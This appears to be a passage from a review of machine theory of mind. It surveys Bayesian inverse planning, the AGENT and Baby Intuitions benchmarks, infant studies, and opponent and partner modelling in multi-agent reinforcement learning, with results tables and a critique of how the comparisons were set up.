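Suppose an agent can step only left or right, with a red object three squares to its left and a blue one three squares to its right. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so a step the wrong way adds 2 to the total penalty compared with a step the right way. With $\beta = 0.8$, an agent that wants red steps left with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.6}) \approx 0.83$, and one that wants blue steps left with probability 0.17. Starting from even odds, one step left raises the probability that the agent wants red to 83%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the agent is more erratic, with $\beta = 0.2$, the same two steps raise it to only 69%. If a wall on the right means the path to either object starts with a step left, that step leaves the probability at 50%.

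This is the type-based reasoning from the corridor example, with goals as the types. Here, though, the planner uses the costs to work out how each type would behave, even in mazes nobody anticipated.

The same method extends to beliefs. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent crosses a campus to eat at a food truck, without knowing which truck, if any, is parked out of sight. The observer scores combinations of a desire and a belief. If the agent walks past a visible truck to check the hidden space, it probably prefers another truck and thinks that truck may be there.

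### AGENT: four scenarios in three dimensions

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, built 8,400 short animations in which a ball, cone or cube moves among objects and obstacles. Each trial starts with one or more familiarisation videos of an agent, followed by a test video that is either expected or surprising. There are four scenarios:

- Goal preferences: the agent goes to one of two objects, and at test it goes to the same object or to the other one, sometimes after the objects have changed places.
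- Action efficiency: the agent gets round or over an obstacle. At test the obstacle is gone or different, and the agent takes an efficient path or a wasteful one.
- Unobserved constraints: the agent makes a detour behind a screen, which then drops to reveal an obstacle that justifies the detour or one that doesn't.
- Cost–reward trade-offs: the agent climbs a medium-sized wall for one object but gives up at the same wall for another. At test it chooses between the two.

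An observer's surprise score is the distance between the path it predicts and the path in the test video. Its accuracy is the share of video pairs in which the surprising video gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

Shu and colleagues adapted ToMnet to these scenes to make ToMnet-G. It receives a list of everything in the scene, with positions, sizes and colours, and learns to predict paths using only videos of expected behaviour. Their Bayesian planner, BIPaCK, receives the same list and rebuilds the scene in a physics engine. It then proposes values for unknowns such as friction, gravity, the agent's reward for each object and the cost of effort. For each proposal, a motion planner finds the path $\hat\Gamma$ with the highest reward minus cost. The closer this path is to the observed path $\Gamma$, the more weight the proposal gets, with likelihood $e^{-0.2\,D(\Gamma, \hat\Gamma)}$,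 where $D$ is the distance between the paths.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The human scores are for a single person. When ten people's ratings were averaged, the surprising video always had the higher rating.

| Training | Observer | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost–reward | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | People | 95 | 91 | 92 | 87 | 91 |
| All types of trial | ToMnet-G | 84 | 98 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
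| All types of trial | BIPaCK | 99 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| One type left out | ToMnet-G | 75 | 66 | 69 | 48 | 65 |
| One type left out | BIPaCK | 98 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| One scenario left out | ToMnet-G | 71 | 65 | 73 | 75 | 71 |
| One scenario left out | BIPaCK | 98 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 94 |

ToMnet-G does about as well as people on familiar types of trial but far worse than them on new ones. Even its score on the familiar types overstates its ability. In two of the four types of goal-preference trial, the less desired object is also harder to reach, and ToMnet-G got every pair right. In the other two, the effort needed to reach an object doesn't help identify the right answer, and ToMnet-G scored 57% and 67%. Shu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to predict that agents avoid an obstacle that takes effort to pass, whatever they had preferred earlier.

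One failure on a left-out type is especially striking. In these trials the surprising agent passes straight through a solid wall, and ToMnet-G rated this as the more surprising video in only 5% of pairs. (The two left-out conditions are not a scale of difficulty, incidentally. For the first, Shu and colleagues trained a separate network on each scenario, so it saw much less variety.)

BIPaCK was weak on trials where the agent jumps over a small wall. It misjudged the effort of jumping and predicted that the agent would walk around the wall. Its score in the unobserved-constraints scenario came from an easier task than inferring an obstacle behind a screen. Shu and colleagues removed the screen from the scene and filled in the missing part of the path before either observer made a prediction, so both observers only had to judge whether a detour suited an obstacle in the data.

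### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

In a 1998 experiment, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left and ignored a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, which suggests that they had taken the ball to be the goal.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned this and similar experiments into videos of simple shapes in a maze seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, then a test trial with an expected or unexpected outcome. The tasks test whether an observer expects agents to prefer particular objects rather than places, keeps different agents' preferences separate, and allows for a preferred object being walled in. They also test whether it expects efficient paths only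 from agents that have been efficient before, and whether it understands that an agent fetches a key only when a barrier blocks its goal.

AGENT's standard training set contains every type of trial, while BIB's 28,000 training episodes show the elements of its test trials only separately. In one training task, an agent crosses the maze to a single object, and in another it chooses between two objects right beside it. The preference test combines these elements, so the agent chooses between objects and walks to the one it chose. The training episodes in both AGENT and BIB show only expected outcomes.

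Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks based on ToMnet, two that predict the agent's next move and one that predicts the next video frame. They measured a network's surprise by its largest prediction error in a test trial. Two scored near 50% on preferences because they predicted a move to the nearer object in about 70% of trials. The third scored 26%, which is worse than guessing, because it had learned to treat the agent's preference as one for a place, a mistake that Woodward's infants did not make.

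### A Bayesian planner that remembers the agent

A year later, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, applied inverse planning to the same videos. Their observer infers the goal in each trial, as in the red and blue example, and carries estimates of each agent's efficiency $\beta$ and preferences from one trial to the next. Efficiency can take five values from 0.2 to 0.8, and the prior over preferences treats all objects alike.

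The arithmetic for preferences is short. If an agent has gone to the blue object in all eight familiarisation trials, and each path leaves no doubt about the goal, the probability that it will choose blue again is $(8+1)/(8+2) = 0.9$. A new agent gets 0.5. The observer's first measure of surprise is how far the test trial shifts this forecast. A move to blue shifts it by 0.1, a move to red by 0.9, and either choice by a new agent shifts it by 0.5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues convert the shift $x$ into a plausibility with the logistic function

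$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,11.81x - 5.96}},$$

which gives 99%, 1% and 51% for the three cases. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make surprising trials plausible, so this is presumably a slip.) Two further measures register a change in the estimated efficiency and a move that no goal explains well. The observer multiplies the three plausibilities.

The scores, again in per cent, compare this observer with the three original networks and two later ones.

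| Task | Bayesian planner | Original networks | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 | 26.3–48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Several agents | 99.2 | 48.2–50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 74.0–81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficient path | 94.9 | 92.8–99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Inefficient agent | 96.6 | 50.1–73.8 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Key and barrier | 98.5 | 67.0–79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 |

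Hein and Diepold (2023) presented the video transformer in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*. It was the first of these networks to do well on preferences, but some of its other successes came from shortcuts. The key was always next to the agent in training and usually far away in the test, yet in 47% of cases the transformer's prediction for the agent's first step overlapped the key. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish even though nobody had used the key.

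Hein and Diepold examined the transformer's activations to see why it treats efficient and inefficient agents alike. Activations in the lowest layers, which process the familiarisation trials, differed between the two kinds of agent, but the difference almost disappeared in the higher layers. So the lowest layers encode something about the agent's past behaviour that the transformer then hardly uses.

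IRENE, a network from *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024), receives a description of the scene instead of the video. It is the first of these networks to have any success at telling different agents' preferences apart, but it scores at chance on the preference task, which looks simpler. The familiarisation trials may explain the difference. In the preference task, each object stays in roughly the same place, so it is hard to tell whether the agent prefers the object or the place, whereas in the task with several agents the objects move around.

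The gap was therefore smaller in 2024 than in 2021 but still wide, and no single network achieved all the gains. In 2025, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* still described neural networks as limited in attributing goals, but its evidence was a comparison from 2023. These results also provide little evidence about large models. Hein and Diepold's transformer has about 772,000 parameters, and the two original networks for which they give figures have under a million each. Both benchmarks were open to more ambitious entries from the start. Gandhi and colleagues explicitly allow extra pretraining, and Shu and colleagues say training from scratch on AGENT alone will not work.

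### How infants did on the same videos

BIB's expected answers came from earlier experiments, most of them with live actors, puppets or much simpler scenes. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed BIB's own videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom and timed how long the infants looked (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023). In the main experiment, 58 infants each did at least one of six tasks, with 47 to 49 infants per task.

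The infants looked significantly longer at the unexpected outcome when an agent switched to a new object (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a wasteful path (p = 0.008). A smaller first experiment had also found both effects. Looking times did not differ significantly in the other four tasks. In the task with several agents, the infants tended to look longer at the supposedly expected outcome, perhaps because only that outcome included an unfamiliar agent. In the task with a key, Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants may not have understood what the key did.

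Stojnić and colleagues also compared the infants' pattern of looking with the surprise of the three original networks. The error was 0.297 for the best network and 0.492 for the worst, compared with 0.143 for a baseline that always registered zero surprise. The networks' higher errors do not necessarily make them poor models of infants, because the infants' average differences were small and any confident model would be penalised. The Bayesian planner, which is confident on all six tasks, might well have a higher error than the baseline too.

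The infants' results support a narrower criticism of the networks. After eight short videos, infants infer that an agent is pursuing a particular object, which the three original networks failed to do after thousands. The evidence about inefficient agents is much weaker. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even these agents to become efficient in a new setting, because looking times did not differ significantly from those for efficient agents. But the task with inefficient agents showed no significant effect by itself (p = 0.119), so the data are also compatible with infants having no expectation. On that task and the three others without a clear result, a model that scores near 100% agrees with the benchmark's designers, but it is unclear whether infants do.

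### What the planners were given

A planner that already has the answer to a test will pass it, so it matters which parts of each solution its designers supplied.

A clean description of the scene does not by itself ensure a high score. ToMnet-G received the same description as BIPaCK and still dropped to 65% on new types of trial. On BIB, IRENE had scene files, as the Bayesian planner did, but scored 48.5% on preferences, while the video transformer scored 80.8% from pixels.

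Both planners depend heavily on their list of possible goals, which assumes that agents want objects. Woodward's experiment tests whether an observer attributes the goal to the object or the place, and an observer with no places on its list cannot get this wrong. If an agent did prefer the left-hand corner, these planners would have the same trouble as the corridor agent whose list of types left out its partner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also largely built the answers to two more of BIB's tasks into their model. For the task with several agents, the model treats each agent's preferences as independent. For the task with an inaccessible goal, it removes unreachable objects from the list and rescales the rest.

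Knowledge of how the world works helps most on the test with the key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built in the rule that a key in the lock removes the barrier. The networks had to learn this rule from 4,000 training episodes with a different layout, and infants had to guess it from eight videos.

The rationality assumption is the hardest to judge. On BIB's tests of efficient paths, the networks do about as well as the planner or better, so they can learn from examples that agents take short routes. On AGENT, where walls, ramps and gaps vary more, ToMnet-G's efficiency score fell to 66% on new types of trial, while BIPaCK's stayed at 97%. A planner can compute a short route past an unfamiliar obstacle. But the agents in both benchmarks are simulations, and their designers made most of them efficient, so the assumption is true almost by design. Mao and colleagues point out that real people have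 limited information, time and thinking ability, and that some researchers expect networks to learn the resulting irregularities from data. In a small example of this, ToMnet identified agents that explored by following a wall, a habit that a planner cannot represent if its only options are efficient or erratic travel towards an object.

Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare IRENE with the Bayesian planner, partly because of these assumptions and partly because of how the planner measures surprise. The networks are scored on their prediction error. For the planner, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose three measures suited to the tasks, tuned them on 220 synthetic episodes similar to the test, and set some coefficients by hand. The synthetic episodes included implausible ones, which the networks never saw. The tuning probably matters less than the choice of measures. BIB only requires a model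 to identify which of two trials is less plausible, and when a single measure determines the answer, any decreasing curve ranks the trials the same way. The coefficients affect the result only when the measures disagree.

Nobody has separated these advantages by removing them one at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to test each measure of surprise on its own but did not report results, and removing the list of goals or the planner would be even more informative. The scores show that a model of planning, with the right goals and physics, is enough to generalise where these small networks fail, but not that people have to write the model by hand. Shu and colleagues leave open whether a network could learn the scene reconstruction and physics that BIPaCK depends on, and suggest pretraining on a wider range of physical scenes as one way to improve ToMnet-G.

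## Models of teammates and opponents built into the player

ToMnet and the inverse planners observe games without playing them, whereas a player has to turn its predictions into moves. It can search ahead using a model of its partner, use the model to choose among prepared responses, or pass the model's output to the network that selects its actions. Players with such a model often outscore players without one, but the model isn't always the reason, because players with a model also tend to have a memory, extra training data or a wider range of partners that the others lack.

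### A library of past teammates

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates it has never practised with. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017) designed PLASTIC for this problem in *Making friends on the fly*. The agent has a library of teammate types, some written by hand and some learned from recordings of earlier teams. As it watches its new teammates, it updates the probability of each type, much as the corridor agent does, but a single wrong prediction can lower a type's probability only by a limited amount, so one odd move doesn't rule out a good match.

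PLASTIC-Model uses the types as simulated teammates. Before each move, the agent plays out many possible continuations and picks the action that does best on average. In PLASTIC-Policy, the agent learns one policy for each earlier team before play begins, then follows the policy for whichever team its new teammates most resemble. This avoids planning during play, which is difficult in simulated robot football because positions and speeds vary continuously. Both versions depend on the new teammates behaving like those already in the library.

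### DRON: opponent statistics beside a Q-network

A Q-network estimates, for each action in the current state, the total reward a player can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, placed a second network beside it and called the result DRON. *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes DRON as the first work in deep reinforcement learning to model opponents. The second network receives a short list of hand-chosen statistics about the opponent. In the simpler version, DRON joins the outputs of the two networks and computes the action values from both. In the other version, several "expert" networks each estimate the values, and the opponent's statistics $\phi$ determine how much weight $w_i$ each expert gets:

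$$Q(s,a,\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i(\phi)\, Q_i(s,a).$$

The basic DRON falls between an explicit and an implicit model of its opponent. It has a separate component for the opponent, but reward alone trains both networks, so that component doesn't have to predict anything about the opponent or describe it correctly.

He and colleagues tested DRON on a football game played on a 6-by-9 grid. The opponent is a program that picks an attacking or defending mode at random before each game. The statistics include how often the opponent has approached or avoided the player, and its latest move. The table gives average rewards, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

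| Player | Against the attacker | Against the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Q-network trained only against the attacker | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Q-network trained only against the defender | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Q-network trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON, joined outputs | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON, mixture of experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

DRON's whole advantage over the ordinary Q-network comes from games against the attacker, where it recovers most of what the Q-network loses by training against both modes. All the players in the last three rows were trained and tested against the same opponents, but the ordinary Q-network received only the current positions and who had the ball, while DRON also received a summary of the opponent's past behaviour. The result shows that the summary is useful. Testing whether it needs a network of its own would require giving the same statistics to the ordinary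 Q-network.

He and colleagues also trained some versions of DRON to predict the opponent's action or mode, which makes the opponent model fully explicit. The average reward of the joined version rose slightly, from 0.660 to 0.672 with actions and 0.669 with modes. The mixture's average reward fell slightly, from 0.675 to 0.664 with actions and 0.672 with modes.

The second game was quiz bowl, in which players hear a question word by word and may interrupt to answer it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so waiting for more clues is better unless the opponent is about to answer. The opponents were recordings of 3,610 people from an online version of the game. DRON received each person's average interruption point, error rate and number of questions answered. The mixture version of DRON earned 1.29 points per question, compared with 0.95 for a Q-network without these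 statistics. The difference was largest against people who usually waited for the last quarter of the question. Against them, the two versions of DRON earned 0.56 and 0.81, while the ordinary Q-network lost 1.01, mostly because it answered too early.

As in football, only DRON had a record of the opponent's habits. The recorded people also couldn't react to the player. Because He and colleagues divided the data by question, the test doesn't separate familiar opponents from new ones.

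### Self-Other Modeling: what would I want if I moved like that?

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did away with the hand-chosen statistics. In their method, Self-Other Modeling or SOM, a player infers another's goal by running its own policy from the other's position. The policy $\pi_\theta$ takes three inputs: the state, the player's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal. When player $i$ sees player $j$ take action $a_j$, it adjusts its estimate $\tilde g_j$ to make that action more probable:

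$$\tilde g_j \leftarrow \tilde g_j + \eta\, \nabla_{\tilde g_j} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j, \tilde g_j, g_i).$$

Here $s_j$ is the state from $j$'s position and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. The player repeats the adjustment about ten times after each move it observes, without changing the policy's weights $\theta$. It then gives the most likely goal to the same policy and chooses its own action.

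This is close to inverse planning, with a learned policy in place of the planner. Nobody has to specify how a sensible agent moves, but the method assumes that the other player acts as the player itself would. It also assumes that the other player has already inferred the player's goal, which is very unlikely on the first move. This assumption comes from the last input, $g_i$: when the player imagines itself in the other's place, it uses its own true goal as the other's estimate of that goal.

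In the coin game, two players share a grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each player has a secret colour. Both receive the square of the number of coins collected in the first player's colour, plus the square of the number in the second player's colour, minus the square of the number in the third colour. Collecting all eight coins in the players' colours would earn 32, but also collecting the four in the third colour would reduce this to 16. SOM players learned to collect more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour.

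Three kinds of player without SOM collected as many useless coins as coins in the partner's colour. One had no model of its partner. The other two predicted the partner's next action, either with an extra output or with a separate network adapted from DRON, and were right about half the time, with five actions to choose from. In this game, fairly good predictions of the partner's next action did not make up for the lack of an estimate of its goal.

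The recipe game is competitive, and only one player can collect the ingredients it needs. SOM won about 75–80% of games against each of the three alternatives, but lost by a wide margin to a player that was told the opponent's goal. In the door game, one player has to stand on a switch while the other goes through the matching door. SOM's lead was smaller there, and it took longer to identify the other player's goal. It first had to learn both roles, because a player that has never headed for a door can't use its own policy to recognise when another player is heading for one.

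The players used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of network with memory, so this comparison is fairer than DRON's. SOM still had an advantage because it knew the list of possible goals and spent extra computation on every move. Raileanu and colleagues also adapted DRON by dropping its hand-chosen statistics, so they did not test the original method. The players in the door game came from a pool of five that all trained together, and Raileanu and colleagues leave play with new partners to later work.

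### LIAM: reconstructing what the other agent sees

A SOM player can see the whole grid, including every move its partner makes. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduces LIAM, a method designed to work when the partner is often out of sight. LIAM uses the partner's private information during training but doesn't need it during play.

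LIAM has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a network with a memory, which summarises the player's own observations and actions up to time $t$ in a vector $z_t = f_w(o^1_{1:t}, a^1_{1:t-1})$. From this vector alone, the decoder has to reconstruct what the partner observes, $o^{-1}_t$, and what it does, $a^{-1}_t$. The loss for an episode of $H$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(f^o_u(z_t) - o^{-1}_t\big)^2 - \log f^\pi_u(a^{-1}_t \mid z_t)\Big].$$

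The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed observation, and the second penalises a low probability for the partner's actual action. Meanwhile, the player's policy takes its current observation and $z_t$ as inputs and learns from reward, which does not change the encoder. After training, the player keeps the encoder and discards the decoder.

In one test, two agents have to reach landmarks of their own colours, but each can see only the other's colour. They exchange messages, and different partners use different codes. The player has to work out its own colour from the partner's messages and from how the partner reacts to the messages it sends. Papoudakis and colleagues used the decoder to read LIAM's estimate of the colour. In one episode, the estimate first gave the three colours nearly equal probability. By the seventh step it favoured blue, and the player set off for the blue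 landmark. After a few more exchanges the estimate changed to red, the correct colour, and the player turned round. On average, LIAM identified both the colour and the partner's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with a player that has a memory but no partner model, and with one whose encoder receives the partner's actual observations and actions even during play. They used the colour game, a food-gathering game and a chase in which the player is the prey. In all three, LIAM's average reward was closer to the fully informed player's than to that of the player without a model. Another player tried to identify which of the ten training partners it faced, as a player with a list of types does. It came close to LIAM in the colour game, but fell well behind when the number of partners grew from ten to a hundred.

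LIAM and the player without a model both had a memory and trained with the same partners, but only LIAM learned from its partners' observations. These contain much more than information about the partner. In the colour game they include the colour the player has to find. In the other two games the partners see everything, while the player sees only what is nearby. Some of LIAM's advantage may therefore come from learning to infer hidden parts of the world. However, the extra data was not sufficient by itself. A method with the same data did worse when it learned to match the player's history with the partner's instead of reconstructing the partner's history.

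All the partners in the tests were also in the training set, so the results don't show how well LIAM works with a new one. The method also works only if the partner's behaviour affects what the player observes. Otherwise, as Papoudakis and colleagues point out, the encoder can only learn an average over the possible partners.

### Overcooked and the cloned human

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether a player that has to cooperate with people benefits from having any model of them. Self-play had already produced strong opponents for people in games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the player. Carroll and colleagues use a small game tree to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive version, the player chooses a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent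 errs. In the cooperative version, it chooses a branch that leads to 8 points if its partner plays well, but the partner errs and both get 1.

Their test game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen divided into squares. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Every soup earns both players 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stay still or interact with whatever is in front of it. The kitchen's layout determines how the players have to cooperate:

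- In Cramped Room, they easily get in each other's way.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each has a kitchen of its own, with one closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter.
- In Coordination Ring, they have to agree on a direction around a narrow loop.
- In Forced Coordination, neither can make a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

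Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each layout and split the recordings in half. They trained a network on each half to imitate the people's moves, a method called behaviour cloning. One clone served as the training partner for a new player, and the other, the "proxy human", stood in for a person in the tests.

Agents trained by self-play or in a population scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the proxy human. Both struggled to match even the clone as a partner for the proxy. The player trained with the clone did better, though not as well as one trained directly with the proxy. The same pattern appeared less strongly with real people. The player trained with the clone did better than the other two in most layouts, and significantly better in some. The clone predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the proxy, so a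 model can be useful in training without being very accurate.

The clone is an explicit model of the partner, but it is only part of the player's training environment. During the game, only its effect on the player's policy remains. Carroll and colleagues also built planners, which use a model at every move. A planner that modeled its partner as optimal did well with a copy of itself and badly with the proxy human. A planner that used the proxy as its model did much better with the proxy, but one that used the clone could do very badly because the players got stuck. This was probably because the planners used deterministic versions of the human models. If such a model predicts that the partner will step aside and the partner doesn't, the planner may wait forever.

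Carroll and colleagues wanted to compare learned players that used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, only one of which benefited from human data. The comparison leaves open whether that player improved because its partner was human-like or because its partner was not a copy of the player. The proxy human was also only mildly novel, because it came from the same kind of network and from recordings of the same layouts.

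### Varied partners instead of human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains agents by self-play from different random starts and saves copies of each agent early, midway and late in training. A new player then learns to cooperate with these frozen copies. Because the different starts produce different conventions and the early copies are clumsy, the new player can't rely on one convention or on perfect play.

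The player has no separate partner model and never sees human data. In Overcooked, it scored higher than agents from self-play and population training, and higher than a player trained with a human clone, both when paired with people and when paired with unfamiliar agents. The methods differed by design in their data and training partners. One used human recordings and the other used a much more varied set of artificial partners, and in these kitchens the variety helped more than the recordings.

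The partners in the pool need to have different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. All the partners in the pool learned to maximise the score, and onion soup scored highest. A person who dislikes onions may insist on tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the person's tomatoes anyway, which ruined the soup. The paper proposes training with a more varied pool, including partners whose preferences lower the score, though the designer still has to think of those preferences.

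People also differ in their conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Coordination Ring with four agents. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained on deliberately different conventions, scored higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). In 2,349 of 5,000 observations from CoMeDi's games with people, one training convention was more probable than all the others combined.

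Partner prediction can also be combined with training on varied partners. Ruhdorfer (2023), in *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, trained Overcooked agents to predict their partner's next action, next goal or network activations. In self-play, these tasks made the agents better at the game but tended to make them worse with other partners. An agent in self-play can predict its partner by learning its own habits in more detail, which may explain this result. When Ruhdorfer added the same tasks to training with a varied population, performance improved on several tests, especially in the Asymmetric Advantages layout.

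The same layout shows what can go wrong without varied partners. The self-play agent on the right, close to the onions, learns only to fill pots, and the one on the left learns only to deliver soup. They do well together, but when Ruhdorfer paired some self-play agents with a scripted partner that filled pots and never delivered, the pair scored zero or close to it. The self-play agent could have delivered the soup itself, but it had never needed to in training.

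### When a separate model helps

Petran and Edelkamp's player with the opponent heat map provides more recent evidence of what such a module contributes. They trained their players with two versions of Q-learning. The first updates its estimates using the reward from the next move. The second uses the rewards from the next three moves, which makes training more stable. The table shows the player's lead over a version without a heat map, in items of food per game, on the sparse map and against the training opponent. The last column shows how much of this lead remained when they replaced the heat map with zeros after training.

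| Fog | Rewards used | Lead with heat map | Lead with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick | Next move | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Thick | Next three moves | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Thin | Next move | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Thin | Next three moves | +0.41 | −0.07 |

Without the heat map, the player lost its whole lead with the more stable version but kept a good part of it with the less stable one, which suggests that the module had also made training more reliable. Each figure comes from at most three training runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The first row leaves out a baseline run in which training collapsed, so it probably understates the benefit.

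The two players chose actions with networks of equal capacity and trained against the same opponent. However, the heat map summarises up to 50 past observations, which the baseline never receives, and the heat map's module had already trained on additional games. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of predicting goals from the effect of having a structured summary of the past.

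Another of their experiments suggests that this matters. They gave both players a map of where the food and the opponent were likely to be, based on the start of the game and later sightings. In thin fog, the lead of the player with the heat map over the baseline dropped from 0.96 to 0.04, because the baseline improved and the player with the heat map got somewhat worse. In thick fog, a lead of 0.60 remained. A simple record of positions was therefore about as useful as the opponent model when the player could see fairly well, but not when the opponent was usually hidden.

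In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) examine what a model of other players should predict. Their player, MIX, has four encoders with memory, similar to LIAM's. Each learns to predict something different: the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, the future state of the game, or the player's own future reward. A further layer learns from the player's reward how to weight the four encoders' outputs before they reach the policy.

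MIX was tested on a three-card version of poker, a chase, a food-gathering game and a football scenario with six opponents. Each of its encoders did badly on its own in at least one game. Predicting future reward worked best in the chase and in food-gathering but poorly in poker, where the opponent's observations, which include its card, were more useful. Predicting actions, the most common choice in earlier work, was generally weak but did well in football. MIX matched or beat the best single encoder in every game except poker, where it came a close second.

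LIAM did well in poker but struggled in the chase and in food-gathering. Its earlier advantage may have come partly from learning about hidden parts of the world, which would explain the food-gathering result, because this version of the game hides nothing. But the chase still limits what the player can see, so that cannot be the whole explanation. A poorly chosen model can also hurt performance. When the opponents were similar to one another, an earlier method that predicts future states did worse in the chase than a player with no model. Differences between the methods generally grew as the opponents became more diverse.

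Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained every method for the same number of steps and against the same opponents. They also repeated some comparisons with encoders of equal total size, and MIX still came first. The player without a model is a weaker baseline because it has no memory and didn't learn from the opponents' private observations. The lack of memory is a particular handicap in poker, where an episode lasts dozens of hands and a player has to remember earlier ones to learn an opponent's habits.

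A variant with a memory controls for some of this by learning all four predictions in one large encoder instead of separate ones. In a version of the chase with everything visible, MIX did better than the player without a model, but this variant didn't. Memory and extra training data therefore can't fully explain MIX's lead in that game.

Every method did worse against opponents it had not met in training, though the ranking stayed much the same, with more noise. In the chase and in food-gathering, these opponents came from the same training procedure as the training opponents. In poker, they were scripted players with different probabilities of betting, one from each region of the strategy space where a single counter-strategy wins. A player that had learned the winning counter-strategy for each region would only need to recognise which one to use.

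Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify the opponent from MIX's combined summary. The probe did better than the same probe on an untrained encoder, so training added information about the opponent's identity. They did not include a player with a memory that learns from reward alone, which might have picked up some of the same information without any prediction task.

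## Partner representations in agents trained only for reward

An agent that has memory and is trained only for reward may learn to represent other players if its reward depends on what they do, even though it isn't trained to predict their actions. Most of the evidence for such implicit models comes from probes.

### Early probes in Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and each agent sees only the pixels of its first-person view. Thirty agents trained together, and their teammates and opponents changed from game to game.

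To find out what an agent represented, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate. Asking these questions about different times, from the distant past to the future, gave 200 features, and they trained a linear probe for each. The probe for "both flags are stray" scored 91% on this agent and 70% on an agent trained by self-play. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random moment when the feature is true above a random moment when it is false, so guessing gives 50%. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread across many neurons after 45,000 games, but a single neuron carried it by about 200,000 games. Probes could read immediately useful facts about the flags earlier in training than facts about the teammate.

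Little of this is an agent model in the strict sense. The neuron tracks the teammate's situation, which predicts the teammate's behaviour only because a player with a flag usually heads for home. The agent may also get part of this information directly from the screen, which displays flag status. The agents did not learn from reward alone, since they also trained on two auxiliary tasks, controlling how the pixels change and predicting rewards, though neither task is directly about teammates.

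The agents could play with unfamiliar teammates. In a tournament with human players, a human paired with an agent had a 5% probability of beating a team of two agents, and no team of two humans beat one. In a separate study, two professional games testers won 25% of their games against a pair of agents after twelve hours of practice. Jaderberg and colleagues did not change the flag neuron's activity to test its effect, so it is unknown whether the neuron helped the agents cooperate with people.

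### Reading destinations in a navigation game

A simpler game makes it easier to ask about a partner's intentions. Matiisen and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a plane. At each step all three agents receive

$$r = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} \min_j d_{ij} - c,$$

where $c$ counts the collisions and $d_{ij}$ measures how far agent $j$ is from landmark $i$. The reward is highest when every landmark has an agent of its own. The agents have no way to send messages, so they have to settle who goes where as they move.

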